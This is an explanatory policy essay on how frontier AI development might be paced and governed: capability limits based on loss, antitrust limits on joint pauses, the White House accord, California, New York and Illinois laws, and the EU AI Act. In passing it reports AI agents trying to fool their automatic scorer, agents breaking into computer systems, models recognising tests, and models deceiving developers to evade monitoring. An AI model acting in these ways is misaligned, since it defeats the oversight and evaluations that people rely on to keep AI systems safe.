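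While Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Google would probably have released them anyway, so the releases are little evidence of whether restraint by one company is self-defeating. Estimating *b′ − b* would require knowing how much faster or less carefully Google worked because the other two had slowed down. A short delay gives rivals little time to change their plans, so both the benefit and the danger of acting alone are probably smaller than in an open-ended pause.

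### A shared limit on capability

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a more formal kind of restraint, in which developers would commit not to cross common limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that even a well-aligned AI could slip out of control if it became too much more intelligent than the people overseeing it. The limits would therefore rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing one.

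Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, together with other tests. It measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing between four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better for both:

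loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct next piece), and perplexity = *e*^loss

This measure is appealing because it is a single number that companies already calculate. It also improves when a company finds a more efficient training method, which a limit on computing power would not account for.

On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, welcomed the disclosure and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss alone. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss measures a model only as it is at the end of pretraining, so it leaves out what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

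| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss but very different abilities. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of, say, 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure. And a limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score by any means. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they tried to fool their automatic scorer. Among Anthropic's recent models, those with more pretraining have scored slightly better on alignment tests, where lower is better, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that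 the more capable models are also better at recognising a test, which makes these scores harder to interpret.

His objection is strongest for the period his examples come from. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. Loss has fallen quickly again since GPT-5.3, so it may be a better warning now than it would have been in 2024. But a limit has to keep working when companies change their methods, and the limit itself would give them a reason to do so.

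Companies would also have trouble comparing their numbers, because they divide text into pieces differently and train on different data, which affects the results. OpenAI calculated its figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Computing power is no longer an easy substitute. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, the level at which California's law begins to apply. He would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, checks on whether a model can evade monitoring, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next.

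Even a perfect measure wouldn't settle who enforces the limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Without those answers, a company that suspects its rivals of cheating has no more reason to hold back than it had before.

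### What rivals can agree without a law

American companies that want to slow down together also have to consider the Sherman Act, the main federal law against anticompetitive agreements. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, whatever the justification, such as agreements to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors not to develop or sell products.

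Safety may not be an adequate defence. Felstead describes a Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation and triple damages.

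The risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies the others, who then pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the problem. Felstead compares three ways of running it:

- If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
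- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend but still lets one company's failed test restrict another's output.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court could condemn it automatically.

Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties would make companies trust a joint pause, but a plaintiff would use them as evidence that an illegal agreement existed.

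Nine days after Amodei's first essay, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business, accusing them of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public statements of support for the same essay are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract, but the suit shows that companies can face a claim before they agree on any detailed plan.

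Officials have been reluctant to grant an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

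Kanter's answer covers some kinds of cooperation more clearly than others. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and the same reasoning should cover warnings about a dangerous capability or a way around a safeguard. That reasoning doesn't clearly cover an agreement about how fast to develop models or when to release them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, finds only partial protection in existing exemptions for joint research. The agencies could clarify what is allowed, but they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article, reports that they asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but hadn't issued one after comments closed in May.

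Without a change in the law, the safest course for each company is to announce its own limits, publish enough for outsiders to check them, and hope that others do the same. OpenAI's and Anthropic's publication of their loss figures fits this pattern. This approach could support modest delays among companies that already want to be careful, but a company that preferred to keep going could do so without breaking any agreement. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies obeying the same law aren't conspiring.

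## What changes when governments adopt the companies' own policies?

Governments have taken practices that leading companies already followed, such as publishing a safety framework, and asked or required every large developer to follow them. They have mostly stopped short of ordering developers to pause. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, compared nine sets of rules and proposals and found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess each model's risks, and reduce them. The nine included state bills, the European Union's code of practice, the Seoul pledges of 2024, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. State bills that went much further than company practice failed, and more modest ones became law.

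Following one breach through all the arrangements makes it easier to see what each adds. Suppose a developer's framework says that any model able to help novices make biological weapons must have a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Tests show that the developer's new model can do this, but the filter isn't ready. A rival is about to launch, and the executives release the model without the filter.

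### The White House accord and the Paris call

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is one of the loosest arrangements. The "super intelligence" in its title is only the president's new name for AI, which he told federal agencies to adopt the same day. The six companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. The internal controls must monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and after deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that access computer systems they shouldn't.

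Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the accord's wording about computer systems to the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. National Law Review points out that the rest is ordinary corporate risk management. The accord has no rules about who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be or what it should test. Companies don't have to publish the results, and the board committee has no instructions for what to do if the auditor finds something serious.

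On December 3 the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Apart from hiring an auditor and forming the internal team, each company has until December 31 to announce a timetable for its technical safety controls and until January 31, 2027 to have minimum standards for them in place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards are internal, so each company presumably writes its own. The companies promised only to "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House wording that Reuters quotes.

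The task force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in early October, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around the beginning of February.

In the example, the internal team ought to notice the missing filter, and so should the auditor, if it is looking at the time. Both would tell the board committee. The board could then stop the release, but it could have done that without the accord. If the board let the release go ahead, nobody would have to tell the government or the public.

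The Paris call for AI safety and security, from November 2026, involves more governments. Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, disclose what their models can do, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments haven't signed. It isn't clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

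A company that had signed the Paris call should probably warn the others that its model lacked the filter, and should switch the model off if harm began to spread. But the company would judge whether the danger was serious enough to act on, and the call would give governments no power to overrule it.

### When a broken promise breaks the law

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences if a company makes it publicly. US federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. Broadly, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. A company that sells a model by promising it has a filter, then leaves the filter out, may have deceived its customers, even though it didn't have to make the promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated broken privacy policies as deceptive.

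The accord contains some statements that an authority could use. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes text in which the signatories tie safe development to building "trust with customers and the public" and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The easiest case would involve a plain fact, such as a company announcing that it had hired an outside auditor when it hadn't. That would be a false statement about its product's safety.

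Most of the accord would be much harder to use, because a court can't easily decide whether a company's controls were "robust", and the company could argue that nobody chose its chatbot because of a board committee. The promise in the example is better evidence because it names a particular safeguard for a particular kind of model. The case would be stronger if the company had repeated the promise to business customers, who may have relied on it in their own safety decisions.

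The penalty can also come very late. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It first gets an order, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. That is why Facebook settled in 2011 but didn't pay its $5 billion fine until 2019. State attorneys general can often seek penalties straight away. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI includes a claim of this general type, about the company's public assurances on testing.

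### What California requires

California's SB 53 applies whether or not a company misled its customers. Since January 1, 2026, it has required large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the law, lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the company's capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security for unreleased weights and risks from models it uses internally. The company must describe its approach to each topic, but the law doesn't set a threshold or require any particular safeguard.

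Every frontier developer must publish a report with a new model that includes basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, describe how far outside evaluators were involved, and list the other steps it took under its framework. It can remove trade secrets and sensitive security information, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

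SB 53 also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which for property means more than $1 billion in damage.

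The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to bring it out. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and did little economic damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fitted this category. Lawyers could argue either way, because the attack grew out of a hacking test, but OpenAI had not designed that test to make its agents deceive it. The law's definition probably needs to be wider, since it may not cover the best-known AI incident of the law's first year.

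In the example, the missing filter isn't a critical safety incident either, at least until somebody gets hurt, so California would have to learn about it another way. The company's release report has to describe the steps it took under its framework, so the company must disclose the missing filter, omit it and publish a defective report, or lie, which is a separate violation. A safety employee could tell the attorney general, and the law would protect them from retaliation. An outsider could compare the framework with the released model, as the Midas Project did when it accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

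The attorney general could then sue for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court would have to decide whether a filter that was missing for three months is one violation or many. The law gives no official the power to delay a release or order a model off the market. The state can ask a court for an injunction under other laws, as it has done in its suit against OpenAI, but a court is unlikely to act before a launch the state doesn't know about.

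The law's scope is a more basic problem. The duty to have a framework covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below that threshold. If the model in the example did too, California might not be able to use SB 53 against its release, however capable the model was. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change this definition of covered models.

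No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in a wider investigation of cybersecurity incidents. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he argued that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks by their models, even during testing. The announcement referred to California's laws in general and didn't mention SB 53.

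### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act closely follow California's law. They use the same computing and revenue thresholds and also require large developers to write a framework and keep to it. The law firm Latham & Watkins sets out the main differences in its guide *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

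| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

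New York's most important addition is a regulator. The final version of the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a notice from the law firm Wiley. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that the office will also enforce some of the act's provisions against large developers. The rulemaking authority could matter more than the fines. If frameworks turn out to be too thin, New York's office may be able to fix part of the problem through rules, whereas California's legislature has to pass a new law.

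CSIS reports that the first version of New York's bill also required outside evaluations, but the requirement met fierce opposition, and the signed text omits it.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law, including its own framework. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may limit note-taking.

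These provisions settle several questions that the White House accord leaves open. Illinois also requires the company to post a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state gets a redacted copy too, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the full evidence.

WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports an objection from TechNet, an industry group, that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". That is a fair description of some of the work, since auditors will have to interpret promises such as taking "appropriate" precautions. But if an auditor can't tell whether a company has kept a promise, customers and regulators can't either, and a written record of that would be useful. Anthropic supported the law and sent representatives to the signing.

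Finding auditors may be harder. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. Illinois may have to decide, for example, whether METR's free access to developers' models counts as a financial interest.

In the example, an Illinois auditor would probably find the missing filter, but perhaps not until months after the release. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) accurately describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The auditor verifies what the company did over the past year, but doesn't inspect each model before launch and isn't asked to judge whether the framework was good.

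The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to a licence in its registration rule. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so the state knows whom it is regulating, but the rule doesn't require the company to show that a model is safe.

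Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to write a separate framework for each one, so the strictest state's rules can affect what customers get everywhere else.

### What the European regulator can do

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who sells a general-purpose model in Europe to document it and have a copyright policy. If the model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if more than 10^25 operations were used to train it, and the European Commission can designate models below that level. A model just short of California's higher threshold would therefore still face the strictest European duties. CSIS adds that the European rules cover more kinds of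 harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

That chapter resembles the companies' own frameworks. A signatory sets levels of risk in advance, decides which it will accept, and goes ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. The main difference is that the regulator sees the reasoning. Signatories give the EU's AI Office largely unredacted copies of their frameworks and of a report on each new model, which is normally due by the time the model goes on sale.

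The code also sets shorter deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone was injured. The code therefore covers more incidents than California's definition does, but Europe's rules mainly concern models on the European market, and an unreleased prototype drove the attack on Hugging Face.

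Developers have had these duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also ask a developer to fix a problem, restrict sales, or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission calls these requests, but it can fine a company that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, so a company with a turnover of $20 billion could pay up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

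In the example, the AI Office could learn of the missing filter from the report on the model, at about the time of release. It could question the company, run its own tests and ask for the model to be withdrawn. Europe doesn't require approval before release, so the company could still launch on the planned day. Even if the model were withdrawn in Europe, the company could keep selling it elsewhere. But this is the only arrangement in force that explicitly allows a regulator to act against the model as well as fine the company.

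The Commission also doesn't have to rely on what the company promised. If the framework had never mentioned a filter, the Commission could still argue that the company had failed to reduce a systemic risk. In California, the attorney general would have much less to enforce without that promise.

### California's plans for testers and an emergency shutdown

California is moving in a similar direction, and Governor Gavin Newsom has signed two laws on outside checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both. The laws should help ease the shortage of credible auditors that Illinois faces, and could help developers that need an auditor under the White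 House accord.

On November 18 Newsom released recommendations from a group of experts he had convened in September. Random Lengths News lists the main ones:

- The state would set minimum safety standards, instead of leaving each company to write its own.
- Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Developers would need verified plans for shutting down a model, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
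- The state could limit the use of AI to build more capable AI.

These are recommendations, and California would need new legislation for most of them. But they would change what happens in the example more than any law already in force. A tester could find the missing filter before release, and a state standard could require the filter regardless of what the company had committed to in its framework. If the company launched anyway, officials could order a shutdown, but only if a missing safeguard counted as an emergency before anyone had misused the model.

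The shutdown proposal is a reversal. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. CSIS reviewed events up to June 2026 and found that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan had kept this "kill switch". Five months later, Newsom's own experts proposed letting the state decide when to use one. The summer's incidents seem to have changed what California politicians are willing to consider.

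### Who could stop the release?

The table compares what would happen to the company that released its model without the filter.

| Arrangement | Who outside might find out | What they could do | Could they stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The auditor | Tell the company's board committee | No, though the board could |
| Paris call | Other signatories, if the company warned them | Object | No |
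| California's SB 53 | Readers of the release report; the attorney general, if staff spoke up | Sue for up to $1 million per violation | Not under this law |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same people, and a specialist state office | Seek penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations | Not under this law |
| Illinois's law, from 2028 | An auditor, up to a year later | Report it; the state could then sue for up to $3 million for repeated violations | No |
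| EU AI Act and code | The AI Office, at about the time of release | Investigate, fine, and ask for withdrawal | Not beforehand, but they could seek its withdrawal in Europe |
| California's November recommendations, if enacted | Independent testers, before release | Report the failure to the state | Possibly, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency |

The US government used export controls, rather than any of these arrangements, to force Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. Those controls had nothing to do with whether Anthropic had kept its promises. American rules that adopt the companies' own policies mostly produce information, followed by a modest penalty. They can make a company think harder before it releases a model without a safeguard, but they don't give anyone the power to stop the release.

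The law could still deter companies more than the fines alone would. A company that broke its framework would have to explain itself to customers, investors and staff, and the violation could help people who sue over harm the model later caused. In the example, the executives would be choosing to break the law, and their own lawyers and safety officer might refuse to go along. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, these consequences probably matter more than a $1 million fine.

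### Why vague promises are safer

A law that enforces each company's own framework can punish the company that made the stronger promise. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models without a filter, after one promised never to do so and the other wrote that it would "consider appropriate safeguards". Only the first company has clearly broken its framework.

Coglianese and Lazer described the same incentive in voluntary plans. SB 53 makes frameworks compulsory, so a company can no longer write nothing, but it still chooses how specific to be. OpenAI answered the Midas Project by saying that its framework had been ambiguous, which shows how useful vague wording can be to a company.

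Companies also don't need to make their promises vague if they can change them in time. Because SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a change, the company in the example could drop the filter requirement the day before the launch and tell the public nearly a month later. It would have to justify the change, which could be embarrassing. But if the change was genuine, the attorney general would have trouble showing that the release broke the framework.

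There is no clear evidence yet that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. SaferAI's researchers found many uses of vague phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in documents that companies wrote before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment eight weeks after the law took effect, but it gave other reasons, which GovAI largely accepted. The effect may be hard to detect because it would consist mostly of promises that lawyers persuaded companies not to make.

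Regulators can reduce the problem by deciding what a framework has to contain. Europe's code partly does this by requiring signatories to define levels of risk and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. New York's new office may be able to demand more detail. Auditors in Illinois could help by reporting that a promise was too vague to check, though the law doesn't clearly require them to. California's experts would go furthest by having the state write the minimum standards, so a company would gain nothing by leaving them out of its own framework.

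### Two documents at Anthropic

Anthropic has dealt with the legal risk by using separate documents. It uses the Frontier Compliance Framework, published shortly before SB 53 took effect, to comply with the law. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) remains voluntary, so California probably cannot enforce a promise that appears only in the RSP as part of the company's legal framework.

Keeping the RSP separate from the legal document has some advantages. Anthropic can set itself ambitious goals in the RSP without risking a fine for missing one, and it can revise the policy quickly when an idea doesn't work. If a single document had to do both jobs, the company's lawyers would have good reason to remove anything it wasn't sure of achieving. The legal document also has to cover some dangers outside the RSP's four threats, such as large cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful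 human oversight, which California includes in its definition of catastrophic risk.

The disadvantage is that the state enforces a different document from the one people have read and argued about for three years. If the company in the example had put its promise about the filter in a voluntary policy and written something looser in its legal framework, it could break the promise without violating the framework. Most customers wouldn't know there were two documents.

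SB 53's ban on misleading statements may close part of this gap. It covers what a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. If Anthropic claimed to be following the RSP when it knew it wasn't, the attorney general could argue that the claim was a false statement under the ban. Courts haven't tested that argument, and it wouldn't help if the company openly admitted it no longer followed the policy.

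### The case for "trust but verify"

The main defence of these laws is that nobody yet knows enough to write better ones. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Newsom commissioned the report after vetoing SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener used the phrase to present SB 53 in July 2025, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

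*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning behind the law. A government that regulates too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by producing evidence. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the law leaves it to them to design their own precautions and disclose the supporting evidence. Public bodies check the companies' claims, and legislators can write stricter rules once they know more.

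The history of Anthropic's policy supports this argument. A legislature that had copied the first RSP into law in 2023 would have locked in safety levels that the company later found too rigid to use. It would also have required tests with a sixfold safety margin that Anthropic soon decided nobody could estimate properly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a similar case, calling compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But the same law would have kept the pause commitment in place when Anthropic wanted to drop it. Flexible rules let companies correct mistakes and abandon burdensome promises, and outsiders can't always tell which is happening.

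California's law also relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. CSIS reports that Wiener's bill gained a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025, when he announced the "trust, but verify" version, but lost it before becoming law. The enacted law instead requires companies to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The state receives summaries of companies' assessments, but SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to enter a company, inspect its records or test a model. Illinois's audits and Europe's powers of investigation provide stronger verification.

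Singer and colleagues accept that more policy should follow SB 53. They want California to develop more capacity for testing, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also think the state's early decisions, such as how detailed a framework must be, will affect its approach for years. It is therefore important to decide soon whether a vague framework is acceptable.

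The report also shows how few people have the expertise to do this work. One of its writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. Their experience is useful to both the state and the companies, but these moves give the state another reason to hire enough experts of its own.

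California's first annual summary of critical incidents is due from January 1, 2027. It will be anonymised, and the full incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The summary may also be very short, because few of the known incidents of 2026 clearly meet the legal definition.

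## Who should decide, companies or governments?

The laws passed so far mostly leave developers to decide whether to train or release a model. Defenders of this arrangement usually cite competence, arguing that companies understand their models and would make better decisions. Critics usually question companies' legitimacy, meaning their right to make decisions that put others at risk. The two sides are often arguing about different questions, because a company can know more about its model than anyone else and still have no right to put the public at risk.

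### What companies know

City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* makes an extreme version of the argument from knowledge. It holds that nobody in government can or should try to work out what to regulate, so the companies causing the disruption will have to do it. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) makes a more moderate case in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He welcomes the White House accord for its flexibility, its use of expert auditors, and the Federal Trade Commission's ability to act on broken promises, though he thinks it leaves important questions open.

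The companies have real knowledge, but it is mostly about what a model can do, which doesn't determine how much risk the public should accept in return for the benefits. Outsiders with access can also learn much of what the companies know, as METR did inside Anthropic.

Companies also know less about their models than supporters of this argument assume. OpenAI and Anthropic both overlooked break-ins by their own agents. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants compulsory audits, says in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. If that continues, developers will lose some of their advantage over regulators, even if regulators learn nothing new.

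City Journal admits that self-regulation requires companies to collaborate, and that AI developers are used to competing. It quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who writes that companies regulate themselves partly to stave off government intervention. If he's right, a government that promised never to step in would weaken self-regulation.

### Companies that judge themselves

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, accepts that Dario Amodei is sincere about the dangers of AI. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way.

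Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf's best argument is his reply that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that an evaluator earning a fifth as much for similar work would eventually apply for one. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

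METR's behaviour since then counts against the prediction of capture. It takes no payment for this work, and in November it publicly contradicted Anthropic. The salary problem would also affect government inspectors, who earn far less than AI researchers, so it is more a reason to pay all monitors well than to prefer public ones. But Karpf's point about compulsion still holds, because Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, which a bank can't do with its supervisor.

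In *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Ramos welcomes a slowdown but argues that companies that profit from a product shouldn't be the only ones assessing its risks and deciding how much risk society should accept. Her objection is about legitimacy, so it would apply even if the companies were entirely honest.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) turns such complaints into six tests drawn from political theory and applies them to six arrangements, four of which appear below.

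| Test | Developers' voluntary commitments | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Act | US regulation of AI medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: could the people affected reasonably accept the reasons given? | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability: can an independent body get information, demand an explanation and impose consequences? | Failing | Adequate | Strained | Strong |
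| Corrigibility: can outsiders correct or halt the system? | Strained | Failing | Adequate | Strong |
| Non-domination: can the people affected challenge decisions? | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity: do decisions happen at the lowest level that can handle them? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience: does oversight keep working if one part fails? | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |

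Rost's main complaint about the voluntary commitments is that developers themselves define what safety means, test whether they have achieved it, and interpret the results. Publishing more information is of limited help if the company chose the definitions behind it.

A public body doesn't automatically do well on these tests either. The British institute failed on corrigibility because it can't block a release or even insist on seeing a model. An elected parliament passed the EU's law, but Rost still rated it as strained on legitimacy, partly because standards bodies without the same democratic authority fill in the details.

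Rost made all the ratings himself and offers the patterns he found as hypotheses. He wrote in April that developers' reports on themselves were the only form of accountability, although METR had already reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025. He also wrote that no institution could compel a developer to withdraw a model, but the US government compelled one to do so two months later. His point about self-judgement has held up better, because Anthropic still decided whether its models had crossed a threshold, even though METR could question that decision.

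### What can go wrong when governments decide

Companies can capture a regulator, so that it serves the businesses it is supposed to control. Large developers can afford to lobby over the details of a rule, and can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small rivals. Congress could reduce the compliance advantage by exempting smaller companies. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require audits only of developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. But an exemption would not stop the largest companies from shaping the rules that still apply to them.

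Legislators also make mistakes that are hard to correct. The FRONTIER Act as introduced uses the same computing threshold as California's law, so it could miss the same capable models. The bill lets the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it, so covering those models would take another act of Congress.

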